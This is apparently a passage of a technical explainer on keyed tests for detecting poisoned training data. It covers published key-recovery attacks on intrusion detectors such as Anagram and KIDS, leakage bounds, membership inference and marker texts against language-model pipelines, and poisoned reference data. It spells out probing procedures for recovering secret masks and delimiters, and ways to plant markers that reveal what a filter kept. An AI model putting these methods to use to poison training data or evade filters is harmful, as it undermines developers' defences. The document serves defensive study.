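
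## How many answers reveal the key, and when to change it

Anyone who submits a batch and finds out whether the defender accepted it learns something about the key. The fourth condition is that nobody can work out the key from these verdicts before the defender changes it. Designers of network intrusion detectors, which monitor incoming traffic for attacks, began using secret keys more than ten years before Cheng and colleagues did. Other researchers then recovered the keys of two such detectors by sending probes and watching for alarms.

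### Anagram's secret mask

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006) presented *Anagram*, a detector that improved on their earlier one, PAYL. PAYL learned how often each byte value (roughly, each character) occurs in normal traffic, and other researchers got past it with a worm that padded its packets until the frequencies looked normal. Anagram instead stores every short sequence of bytes from normal training traffic in a Bloom filter, then scores each new packet by the share of its sequences missing from the filter. After 90 hours of training on a university department's web traffic, a version using five-byte sequences detected every attack in the test, with false alarms on about 0.006% of packets.

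An attacker could still pad packets with whole sequences copied from normal traffic. Wang and colleagues tried this, and Anagram caught every attack because at least 15% of the sequences still had to carry the attacker's code. To prepare for better disguises, they added a secret mask:

1. The defender draws a random string of 0s and 1s, for example 100 digits long, and repeats it along the packet.
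2. The bytes that line up with a 1 form one part, and the bytes that line up with a 0 form the other.
3. Anagram scores the two parts separately and uses the higher score.

An attacker who doesn't know the mask doesn't know where to put the padding so that both parts look normal. A completely random mask worked badly because it broke up the byte sequences, so Wang and colleagues required every run of 0s or 1s in the mask to be at least ten digits long. On average, these masks gave about as many false alarms as the plain detector, but the rate varied more.

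The rule about runs also makes the key short. There are only about 4.5 million ways to divide a 100-byte stretch into two parts with such runs, so the key has about 22 bits. But an attacker doesn't even need to try them all. Wang and colleagues assumed that nobody could learn the mask without first breaking into the machine. Pastrana and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Anagram Revisited*, showed that an attacker can recover it by sending packets for a short time and seeing which ones raise an alarm. Pastrana Portillo's doctoral thesis, *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (2014), gives the method:

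1. Start with a packet that the detector accepts.
2. Replace the first ten bytes with bytes that hardly ever occur in normal traffic, which raises an alarm. Restore the original bytes one at a time until the alarm stops. The packet is now one odd byte away from an alarm.
3. Put a single odd byte at each later position in turn. If it raises an alarm, that position belongs to the same part as the start of the packet. If it doesn't, the position belongs to the other part.

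The result can be wrong near a boundary, so the attacker repeats the process with several packets and takes a majority vote. In the thesis's tests, the attack recovered two-part masks without error using 40 packets. For masks with three to seven parts, the average error was at most 8%.

Recovering a mask took 40 seconds to two minutes on average. The thesis gives an average of 100 to 6,000 probes, but 100 can't be right for 40 packets, because moving one byte through 128 positions takes about 128 probes, and doing that 40 times takes about 5,000. The scale on the thesis's own chart of probes goes up to 400,000.

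An attacker who knows the mask can evade the detector more easily than if there were no mask. The mask cuts the packet into pieces and joins them in a new order, which creates unfamiliar byte sequences at the joins even in honest packets. The defender therefore has to raise the alarm threshold, and an attacker who knows where the joins are can hide malicious code there. The mask may also cut a suspicious word in two, so that it no longer matches a list of known attacks.

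In the thesis's example, a malicious web script with ordinary padding scored 0.45 on the detector without a mask, which was high enough to raise an alarm. On the masked detector, the script scored 0.53 with ordinary padding and 0.38 after the attacker arranged the padding to suit the mask. Both scores are below the masked detector's higher threshold of 0.55, so by these figures the higher threshold would have let the script pass even before anyone learned the mask.

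Pastrana Portillo does not claim the attack would work against a live network. An outsider can easily send packets but doesn't normally see the alarms, and thousands of strange packets may attract attention. The attacker might need an accomplice inside, temporary access as an auditor, or a measurable difference in how long the detector takes to process good and bad packets.

### Delimiters as a key

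*Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection* (Mrdovic and Perunicic, 2008) describes a detector built explicitly on Kerckhoffs's rule. The detector splits web traffic into words at delimiters such as spaces, slashes and full stops. During training it stores all the words it finds. It then scores each packet by the percentage of its words that are new.

While looking for the best delimiters, Mrdovic and Perunicic noticed that almost any set of characters would work. Splitting "/news/today" at the slashes gives "news" and "today", while splitting it at the letter "e" gives "/n" and "ws/today". Each set produces its own vocabulary of normal words, so they made the set of delimiters the secret key.

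They trained the detector on traffic from their department's web servers, then tested it on a week of normal traffic and 15 attacks. They repeated the test with several random keys and published these results:

| Delimiters | Words learned | Normal packets scoring above 20 | Lowest score of any attack packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set of 20, chosen to suit web traffic | 33,000 | 1 to 10 a day | 55 |
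| Secret set of 20 random characters | 42,000 | 20 in the week | 55 |
| Secret set of 15 random characters | 50,000 | 31 in the week | 56 |

The random keys hardly affected detection. To see whether they also stopped disguised attacks, Mrdovic and Perunicic took four versions of one attack and replaced its random filler with familiar words such as "GET" and "HTTP", separated by full stops. With the public delimiters, this disguise lowered the scores from 76–79 to 45–59. With the secret sets, it raised them slightly, to 62–68 for one key and 74–84 for the other.

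This is weak evidence that the key helps. Even the lowest of these scores was far above those of most normal packets, which were below 10, so the open detector would also have caught the disguised attack. Mrdovic and Perunicic wrote the disguise by hand for the public delimiters and did not try to learn the secret ones. They still concluded that without the key, knowing the algorithm would not help attackers at all.

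In 2010 Mrdovic and Drazenovic presented KIDS, a keyed detector in which the key affects both the learned model and the scores. Tapiador and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, found that recovering the key was "extremely simple" for an attacker who could send requests and get feedback. They described attacks for two settings, each needing only a small number of queries, and concluded that KIDS does not have the security properties its designers claimed.

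### Why the length of the key misled

In theory, the delimiter key looks strong. Mrdovic and Perunicic drew their delimiters from the 119 ASCII characters numbered 9 to 127, which gives about 2^74 ways to choose 20. A computer trying a billion keys a second would need more than 700,000 years to test them all.

But an attacker can test each character separately. Suppose "news" is one of the words the detector has learned. To find out whether # is a delimiter, the attacker sends a packet filled with

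news#news#news

If # is a delimiter, the detector finds three familiar words, the score is 0 and the packet passes. If it isn't, the detector finds one long unfamiliar word, the score is 100 and the packet raises an alarm. The attacker then tests the next character by sending the same packet with $ in place of #. Recovering the whole key takes 119 packets, plus however many it took to find a first familiar word.

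An attacker can't recover the key of a good cipher piece by piece like this. If a guess at a 128-bit key gets 127 bits right, the decrypted message still looks random, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was close. All the bits have to be right at once, so each extra bit doubles the work. In the delimiter scheme, each extra candidate character adds only one probe. Anagram has the same weakness, because a single odd byte reveals which part of the mask covers one position.

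A key may also contain bits that make no difference. The polynomial test has about 2^71 keys, but they produce only about 450 million different behaviors (equivalent to about 29 bits), because many polynomials act alike and their order doesn't matter. If a defender used the same key for every batch, the attacker could simulate all 450 million candidates and rule out those that don't match the verdicts so far.

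An attacker can collect verdicts much faster from a per-record filter than from a whole-dataset test. With a whole-dataset test, a supplier who delivers one batch a month gets 12 verdicts a year, so collecting 119 would take almost ten years. With a per-record filter, a supplier who can see which records the defender kept learns as much from a single delivery of 119 records.

### How much a verdict can reveal

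A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible keys. Identifying one of 2^b equally likely keys with certainty therefore takes at least b answers. For the delimiter key this minimum is 75, so testing the characters one by one, which takes 119 probes, is close to the most efficient attack possible.

Answers that the attacker can mostly predict reveal less. If only 1% of probes raise an alarm, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, so finding the delimiter key would take more than 900 verdicts. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* describes a similar general limit from a 2025 paper by Masahiro Kaneko and Tim Baldwin. If each answer reveals I bits about the attacker's target, reducing the attacker's error rate to ε takes at least log(1/ε)/I queries.

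These limits apply to attackers who want to know the secret. To poison a model, an attacker only needs one harmful dataset that passes. Suppose every harmful dataset has a pass probability of at most p when the attacker knows nothing about the key. After seeing t verdicts on other data, the attacker's chance of success with a harmful dataset is at most

2^t × p

To see why, imagine a second attacker who guesses the t verdicts instead of asking for them. With probability 1/2^t, every guess is correct and this attacker submits the same final dataset as the first. But the second attacker has no information about the key, so their chance of success can't exceed p. The first attacker's chance is therefore at most 2^t times p.

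If p is 2^-128, an attacker who has seen 40 verdicts has at most a 2^-88 chance of passing. If p is 1%, the limit on that chance reaches 100% after seven verdicts. Seven verdicts may not be enough to break such a test, but the pass probability alone doesn't rule it out. A designer who claims a pass probability of 1% therefore has to show separately that the test withstands probes.

Attackers can use verdicts without working out any part of the key. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) simulates attackers with a method called Anchor Points. The attacker submits a range of samples to a classifier, notes which ones it accepts, and generates many variations on those. The method needs no knowledge of how the classifier works. Against a test whose key never changes, an attacker could likewise start from an accepted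 batch and make it a little more harmful each time.

### Secret weights and noisy answers

A more elaborate secret doesn't necessarily take longer to discover by probing. Suppose the bank sorts transfers into 1,000 ranges and secretly gives each range a weight. It rejects a new batch if the average weight differs too much from that of the reference data. An attacker can take an accepted batch of 1,000 records and find how many must be moved from one range to another before the bank rejects it. This takes about ten probes, halving the possibilities each time, and the result shows how far apart the two weights are. Repeating this for every range takes roughly 10,000 probes, plus about 1,000 more to find the sign of each difference. If two weights are too close to trigger a rejection, the attacker has to combine several ranges. The attacker can then write a harmful batch in which the weights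 cancel out.

The bank could use many secret sets of weights at once. The result is a linear sketch, a short summary of a long list of numbers made by multiplying the list by a matrix, often a random one. Hardt and Woodruff proved in 2013 that such sketches can't reliably estimate the overall magnitude of a list when an attacker chooses each list after seeing the earlier estimates. The attacker needs only a number of queries polynomial in the sketch's length. This holds even when the sketch is almost as long as the list and its owner has unlimited computing power.

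Answers can also reveal a secret neural network. One of the best papers at Eurocrypt 2025, according to the cryptology research association IACR, shows how to extract a deep network's parameters in polynomial time from the labels it assigns. Polynomial time can still mean a very large number of queries, but a designer who uses a network's weights as a key can't assume that giving only yes-or-no verdicts will protect them. The scrambling that protects Naor and Yogev's Bloom filter from queries wouldn't help here, because it would leave a conformance test without power.

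The defender can also make the verdicts less informative by adding noise. Sethi and colleagues mention a classifier that gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. Each verdict then carries at most 0.28 bits, so the minimum for the delimiter key rises from 75 verdicts to about 270. But the classifier would also accept a fifth of the bad data it had correctly identified, which is a large loss for less than a fourfold increase in the minimum.

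Differential privacy is a more systematic way to limit what answers reveal. It requires that changing any one part of the secret data multiplies the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means less leakage. The 80% classifier has an ε of about 1.4, because an answer is at most four times as likely under one key as under another. A defender can treat many independent keys as the secret data, run the test with each, add a little noise to the number of rejections, and announce only the overall verdict. No single key then has much influence on the verdict, and the noise is likely to change it only when the vote is close.

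Hassidim and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to protect algorithms that process streams of data. The number of independent copies needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of times the answer changes, so a hundred times as many copies can handle about ten thousand times as many changes. But most of the copies must give the right answer for any data chosen without knowledge of their secrets. For a keyed test, that means most keys must reject any given harmful dataset, which is the first condition again.

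### One key or a new key each time

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem of key recovery by drawing new polynomials for every batch. Old verdicts then reveal nothing about the next key. But a new key also gives the attacker a new chance to get lucky. If a harmful batch passes with probability p, the chance that it passes at least once in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At a pass probability of 5%, the attacker has a 51% chance of success after 14 tries, without changing anything in the batch.

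| Pass probability | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

With a permanent key, resubmitting a batch is pointless because the verdict stays the same. The attacker can submit different harmful batches, but the rejections don't help much. Every verdict before the first pass is a rejection, so the attacker could have written the whole series in advance. The chance that at least one of N batches passes is therefore at most N × p, where p is the chance that a single harmful batch passes. For 14 batches and a p of 5%, that limit is 70%. The limit applies only if every submission is harmful. An attacker who also submits harmless batches as probes gets both acceptances and rejections and can learn the key much faster.

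*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the advantage of repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after children who ask for something until their parents give in. Lucas and colleagues studied defences against attackers who alter a picture slightly so that an image classifier gets it wrong. One such defence, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They compared the usual version, which draws new noise for each prediction, with a version that always reuses the same noise. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and calculated what would happen if an attacker kept resubmitting it. With repeated attempts, the version with new noise became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per prediction, the number the original defence used.

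They also tested whether new noise helps against an attack designed for each version of a defence. New noise made almost no difference for two of the three defences they studied, including randomized smoothing at its usual settings. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, which usually removes the attacker's alterations too. The table shows how often the classifier was still right under attack.

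| Noise in DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same noise every time | 67% |
| Two noise patterns in turn | 83% |
| New noise every time | 88% |

Rotating through just three noise patterns worked as well as using new noise every time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, which needs no randomness. Varying the noise still added 21 percentage points. An attacker can tailor an alteration to noise that never changes, much as a poisoner can tailor data to a published key.

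Repeated attempts could cancel this gain. If every picture had an 88% chance of surviving each attempt, only 68% would survive three attempts, about the same as with fixed noise. The real decline would be smaller if mostly the same pictures failed each time. Users of an image classifier can also often try again for free, whereas a supplier of training data has to deliver a batch and may lose the contract.

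To combine some advantages of both approaches, the defender can keep one long master key and use a cryptographic function to derive each batch's key from the master key and the batch's contents. Identical batches then always get the same verdict, but even a small change to a batch produces an unrelated key. Probes can't reveal the master key bit by bit because the function hides it. An attacker can still change one record and try again, so the defender also has to limit the number of attempts.

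A limit helps most when the pass probability is already low. If each harmful batch has a 5% chance of passing and the defender drops a supplier after three rejections, the attacker has a 14% chance of getting a batch through. That is still high for a single supplier, and the attacker may be able to register under several names. The defender can lower the pass probability by testing each batch under three independent keys and rejecting it if it fails under any of them. This cuts the 5% to 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, but a false-alarm rate of 5% per key could rise to as much as 15% for the batch. Neither measure stops a dataset that passes under every key.

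Defenders can also accidentally give attackers extra tries. If an engineer treats a rejection as a glitch and reruns the test with a new key, the attacker gets another chance without resubmitting anything. Two automatic retries would raise a 5% chance of passing to 14%. A rejected batch should stay rejected unless someone finds a fault in the test.

### Replacing a key after an attack

How much work it takes to replace a key depends on whether the detector must be retrained. Anagram compares both parts of a packet with the same stored sequences, so the defender can change the mask without retraining. Pastrana Portillo suggests choosing a new mask for every packet, which would stop the attack, although the thesis did not measure the effect on detection. Changing the delimiters changes the vocabulary, so the detector must be retrained on normal traffic. Mrdovic and Perunicic estimate that this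 takes only minutes, but the defender must have kept records of that traffic. Changing the polynomials in Cheng and colleagues' test takes almost no work.

None of this removes poison that has already passed the test. If the bank accepted the attacker's two large transfers in June, they are still in the training data in July, and the fraudulent transfer of 70 goes through even if the bank has changed the key. In encryption, too, a new key doesn't protect messages the enemy has already read.

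The bank has to test its old batches again under new keys, discard those that fail, and retrain the filter on the rest. Repeated testing helps the bank, because a harmful batch with a 5% chance of passing each test has to pass every one. But with 100 clean batches and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the bank would also wrongly discard about five clean batches in each round.

If the attacker learned the old key, testing with a new one may not expose all the poisoned data. Sethi and colleagues argue that very strict classifiers can make recovery harder, because an attacker who probes one learns to produce data that closely resembles honest data. A keyed test could have the same effect by teaching the attacker what clean data looks like. The defender should therefore record who supplied each batch and which key was in use when it arrived. If a key leaks, the defender can then remove everything an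 untrusted supplier delivered while that key was in use, including batches that pass the new test.

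## What a training pipeline reveals about the data it kept

The researchers who recovered the keys of Anagram and KIDS could see which of their probes raised an alarm. Someone who poisons training data may not get this feedback, because the developer filters the data in private and may release the model months later. The danger from probing therefore depends on how much an outsider can learn about which data the developer kept.

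Cheng and colleagues warn about attackers who can alternate between learning and testing. Such an attacker may submit poisoned records and infer from a change in the model's behaviour that they passed the test. The training schedule affects how easy this is. With incremental training, the model updates after every new record, so the attacker can link a change in behaviour to a single record. With periodic retraining, the developer collects records in a buffer and retrains after a fixed number of queries or when performance drops, which mixes the effects of many records.

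### Rejection notices and frequent retraining

A supplier who sells training data may learn directly which records failed the test, because the buyer has to say which ones it won't pay for. An honest supplier has good reason to ask why those records failed, so an attacker posing as a supplier can ask too and get the same answers.

Frequently retrained systems give answers to anyone who can both contribute data and use the model. A spammer can send messages that a spam filter will learn from, then check which later messages reach an account the spammer controls. The bank's fraud filter has the same weakness. Suppose the bank now filters records one by one, and the attacker's transfers of 130 and 140 arrive along with the customers' 25 and 45. If the bank keeps the customers' transfers, its new threshold depends on which of the attacker's it also keeps:

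| Attacker's transfers kept | New threshold |
|---|---|
| Neither | 61.7 |
| Only 130 | 68.9 |
| Only 140 | 69.6 |
| Both | 75.0 |

A fraudulent transfer of 70 goes through only if the bank kept both of the attacker's records. An attacker who knows the other records and can find the exact threshold can tell from it whether the bank kept each of the two.

Poisoning defences can also leak information in this way. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates look alike, since they may be one attacker with several accounts. The target participant's photos were mostly of one person, and the attacker joined the training with other photos of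 that person. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold suppressed both participants, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photos. The attacker could use this to judge correctly whether the target was taking part 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that didn't exploit the defence.

### Published datasets and filter code

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) note in *Curation Leaks* that developers routinely publish curated datasets and that some also publish quality scores. If a keyed per-record filter produced the dataset, attackers can look up which of their records passed. Publishing the filter's code is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle and does not by itself reveal which records passed. But an attacker who has both the code and the dataset can check candidate keys against the published selection.

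Wahdany and colleagues show that published results can also expose reference data. They studied a method that scores each public image by its similarity to the closest image in a private reference set. In one test with published scores, their attack identified 98.4% of the private images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Given only the list of selected images, it found every private image that was the closest match for at least one public image. The attacker had to know the method and have a set of candidate images to check.

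An attacker who has the code for a filter with no secret key can learn a lot about which records it kept, even without the dataset. In *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker runs a known selection method on many overlapping samples and notes which records it keeps choosing. The paper measures success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record not used for training. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For image models trained on a fifth of the available data, the attack reached 0.84, compared with 0.70 for a standard attack. A secret key would hinder the attack, unless most keys select similar records.

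### Membership inference

Many commercial developers publish neither the data nor the filter, but outsiders can still try membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the finished model's training data. Language models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text from their training data than to other text. Some text gets a high probability even if the model never trained on it, so stronger attacks also compare the model with reference models. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

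Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test LiRA at scale. Under typical training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest target, with about a billion parameters, it was only 0.55. Repetition raised the AUC, from 0.62 when a small model was trained once on all the data to 0.74 when it was trained twice on half of it.

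*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise figures. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, which served as a nearly identical reference model. For new documents inserted once, the AUC for detecting insertion was at most 0.57 without a reference model and 0.77 with this one. Even with it, the basic attack caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

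Training on a document also makes similar documents more predictable. After scientific papers were inserted into the training data, the model got better at predicting scientific papers it had never seen. This improvement was larger than the inserted papers' extra improvement over their held-out partners. An attacker who compares inserted papers with unrelated web posts can therefore mistake a general improvement on scientific papers for evidence that the model trained on those particular papers.

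Groups of documents are much easier to detect. With the twin, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a group, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Reaching the same detection rate took 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier published version of the model. After the raw model was turned into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

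### Marker texts

An attacker can make detection easier by planting a marker, a text designed to leave a recognisable trace in the model. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for writers who want to know whether a developer trained on their books. Detection of long sequences repeated many times reached an AUC of 0.75 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Hubble* (2025) measured the effect of repetition in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The AUC was 0.52 to 0.58 with one copy, depending on the text and the attack, 0.72 to 0.94 with 16 copies, and at least 0.98 with 64.

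These attacks rely on the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which a commercial service may not disclose. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's written output. It edits a dataset so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then checks for those pairs in generated text. The method worked even when the edited data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens, but a marker would usually be far more diluted in pretraining.

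A model can also produce a marker without having trained on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a model that still completed 40% of a set of texts word for word after it was retrained without them. Many of those texts had near-copies elsewhere in the data or followed simple patterns.

A long random string avoids most of this problem. BIG-bench, a collection of test questions for language models, includes such a string in its files so that developers can find and exclude them. *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string, and that Google chooses not to filter on it. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google looks for the benchmark questions instead. Outsiders could therefore tell that some text containing the string had got through two production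 pipelines. But the string appears on many pages, and its survival reveals very little about how the filters treat anything else.

### How a filter can strengthen the signal

Debenedetti and colleagues found that data filters can make membership inference far more accurate. Their main example is deduplication, which removes repeated records and, in some versions, deletes every copy. An attacker who wants to know whether an image is in the training set can add a copy with the wrong label. If the original is there, the filter deletes both, and the model never learns the wrong label. If it isn't, the copy stays and the model memorises the wrong label.

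The attacker then only has to check whether the model learned a label that it is very unlikely to have learned any other way. In experiments on small image classifiers, this attack found 98% of the target images at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, while LiRA found 2.7%. When the filter kept one copy of each duplicate, the attack found 41%. The paper also describes a version for text.

Filters for near-duplicates have a threshold for how similar two records must be to count as duplicates. Debenedetti and colleagues raise the possibility that, if a developer reuses the threshold, an attacker could infer it from the near-duplicates that survive one training run and use it against the next. This would be close to recovering a secret key. Small random changes to the threshold wouldn't stop their attack, because it tolerates errors of about 2%.

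Filters on a model's output can also leak information about its training data. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot blocked output that repeated its training data, and Debenedetti and colleagues used this filter to work out the data's exact cutoff date. The attack worked on a commercial product, but it revealed a date rather than a secret key.

### How many bits a release can leak

A whole-dataset test gives one verdict per training run, so an attacker learns at most one bit from each released model, however precisely they measure it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that Claude Opus 5 reached the EU market in July 2026, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 for September. Even if a developer reran the test for a new model every two months, an attacker would need more than 12 years to collect the 75 bits for the delimiter key in the previous section.

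A per-record filter gives a separate verdict on every marker. If an attacker reads each verdict correctly with probability a, one marker carries at most

1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

At 60% accuracy, each marker reveals 0.029 bits, so 1,000 markers in a single release reveal 29 bits. In principle, that is enough to single out one key from about 500 million, and three releases would be enough for the delimiter key. At one release every two months, that would take months instead of years.

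The table applies the formula to the AUCs that Banaei and colleagues measured for single copies. The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the attacker turns each score into a yes-or-no guess. Using the scores themselves would yield up to about 50% more.

| Reference model | AUC | Accuracy of each guess | Bits from 1,000 markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 55% | 7 |
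| Earlier published version | 0.60 | 57% | 14 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.75 | 68% | 96 |
| Exact twin | 0.77 | 70% | 119 |

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on its secret data, so the top two rows are more realistic for them.

An actual attack needs more markers than this minimum. To recover the delimiter key, for example, an attacker needs an answer for each of 119 characters. At 60% accuracy, being 99% sure of each answer takes about 130 markers per character, or around 15,500 in total. The attacker would still get about one character wrong, but all of the markers could go into the same training run.

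### What stands in the attacker's way

The limit of 29 bits applies only if the filter is equally likely to keep or reject each marker. If it rejects 1% of them, most verdicts are predictable and 1,000 markers carry only about 1.2 bits. To write markers close to the filter's boundary, the attacker needs some knowledge of where it is. The attacker also has to write all the markers for a release in advance, so adjusting each probe after seeing the last result, as the attack on Anagram did, would take many releases.

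Other filters hinder the attacker even more. A marker may be missing because the crawler never found the page, because a quality filter removed it, or because the keyed filter did. If the other steps discard half of the markers at random, the 29 bits of leakage fall to about 7, and if they discard 90%, to only 0.3. The leakage falls roughly with the square of the share that survives, so the attacker would need about 100 times as many markers to make up for a 90% loss.

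The attacker's best way to improve accuracy is to repeat each marker. By the *Hubble* figures for passages from little-known books, 1,000 different markers together carry only two or three bits, while 16 markers with 64 copies each carry about 13 in total. Deduplication would remove the exact copies, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) considers markers that differ slightly from one another, which a filter for exact copies would miss.

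No published attack appears to have recovered a filter's secret key from a production training run. These obstacles together may explain why, though few developers are known to use keyed filters at all.

### What the defender can do

Delaying a model's release only helps if the key changes in the meantime. Otherwise, waiting six months only postpones the leak by six months, and the markers still carry the same number of bits. Delay also makes the model's knowledge out of date. According to Anthropic's summary, the company collected some of the data for Opus 5 as late as July 2026, the month of release.

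Developers can also stay silent about what they reject. Anthropic's summary covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". On its research blog, however, Anthropic has described several classifiers it tested for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in pretraining data. Describing a method while keeping individual verdicts private fits Kerckhoffs's principle. But honest suppliers can't correct mistakes they don't know about, and anyone can still test the released model.

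Limits per source reduce the number of markers. If the developer accepts at most ten records from each source, one source yields no more than 0.3 bits at 60% accuracy, and an attacker needs 100 sources to get 29 bits. But the developer loses most of the data from large honest sources, and attackers can get around the limits by placing text on many other people's sites. Limits therefore work best when the developer knows who is behind each source. *AI Data Security* (2025) is official guidance from US security agencies and international partners on risks from the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. The first of its ten steps, according to the same article, is about verifying data sources.

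*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds advantages in removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. However, a keyed filter that judges each token could reveal more about its decisions, since a marker of 500 tokens could receive up to 500 verdicts instead of one.

Another option is to add noise to the selection. When Wahdany and colleagues did this with differential privacy, the share of private images that the attack identified fell from 98.4% to 5.4% at a weak privacy setting (ε = 100) and to 1.1% at a stricter one (ε = 10). They left a thorough study of any loss of model quality for later work.

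The developer could also train on untrusted data first and let the model forget the details. In *Hubble*, one-billion-parameter models did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Banaei and colleagues also saw strong forgetting, but in their run early documents were about as detectable at the end as late ones. The learning rate was higher early on, so the model learned more from each early document, which roughly cancelled out the extra forgetting. A developer who relies on the order of the data should therefore test whether it works, using their own markers.

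## When the reference data may be poisoned too

An enemy has no influence on a cipher's random key, but a keyed test also depends on reference data, some of which the attacker may have written. Cheng and colleagues assume that the defender has a safe subset to start from. Many other defences rely on the same assumption. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), for example, studies filters built from a clean initial dataset "that the poisoner cannot corrupt". Developers who collect all their data from the internet may not have such a dataset.

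### The same poison in both samples

Suppose honest records follow a distribution P and the attacker's records follow a distribution Q. If a fraction a of both the reference data and the new batch is poison, no key can help:

1. Both samples come from the same mixture, (1 − a)P + aQ, and they still match after any key applies the same function to every record.
2. The null hypothesis is therefore true under every key, so a test with a 0.05 cut-off accepts the batch about 95% of the time, as it would honest data.

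An open test that uses all the keys at once fails in the same way, and the attacker doesn't need to know the family of tests. To get past the polynomial test with clean reference data, the attacker had to solve 39 equations, but here the attacker only has to submit the same kind of poison twice.

If the poison fraction is a in the reference data and e in the new batch, the difference between the two distributions is

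[(1 − e)P + eQ] − [(1 − a)P + aQ] = (e − a)(Q − P)

The test can only detect the difference e − a. Suppose a is 4% and e is 5%. By the Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula, a defender with clean reference data would need about 1,480 records on each side to detect the 5%. With the contaminated reference data, the difference is only 1% and the defender needs 37,000 records on each side, although the model still trains on the full 5%.

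Contamination also makes rare features less useful. Suppose no honest customer of the bank transfers more than 1,000 euros, but all the attacker's transfers are larger and make up 5% of the new records. With clean reference data, a single such transfer would be suspicious, and 60 new records would include at least one about 95% of the time. If 4% of the reference transfers already exceed 1,000 euros, the bank has to distinguish 5% from 4%, which takes about 3,300 records from each dataset for a 50% chance of detection.

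The test may also reject the wrong suppliers. A clean batch differs from the contaminated reference data by 4%, so with about 2,300 records in each, the test would reject the clean batch half the time but pass a batch with 4% poison 95% of the time.

This works only if the reference data and the new batch contain the same kind of poison. If the reference data contains unusually large transfers and the new batch contains unusually small ones, the differences don't cancel.

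Choosing the reference data secretly doesn't solve the problem. The key in Bergadano's keyed learning can select which examples the learner uses, but a random subset of contaminated data contains the same share of poison on average. If 4% of the data is poisoned, a random 1,000 records would include about 40 poisoned ones, and rarely fewer than 28. A random subset of 100 has a 1.7% chance of being clean, and the defender couldn't tell whether it was.

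### How much contamination makes detection impossible

*Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) analyses this problem as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender has reference records from a source X and must decide whether a new sequence of records also comes from X. The attacker wants the defender to accept a sequence from a different source, Y.

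1. The attacker adds fake records to the reference data until they make up a fraction α of it, then shuffles everything. In another version of the game, the attacker replaces records instead of adding them.
2. The attacker may also alter the new sequence, up to a limit on the average change per record.
3. The defender compares how often each value occurs in the two datasets, then accepts or rejects the new sequence.

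The defender knows α but not which records are fake. The defender's false-alarm rate must shrink exponentially as the new sequence gets longer, for any honest source and any fakes the attacker chooses. Within that limit, the game is zero-sum, because the defender tries to minimise the chance of accepting the attacker's sequence and the attacker tries to maximise it.

Barni and Tondi prove that for long sequences, the defender's single best strategy is to consider every possible set of fakes, remove the set that makes the remaining reference data fit the new sequence best, and reject only if the fit is still poor. Any other test that compares frequencies and meets the false-alarm requirement accepts everything that this one accepts. A secret key that chooses among such tests therefore can't improve on it.

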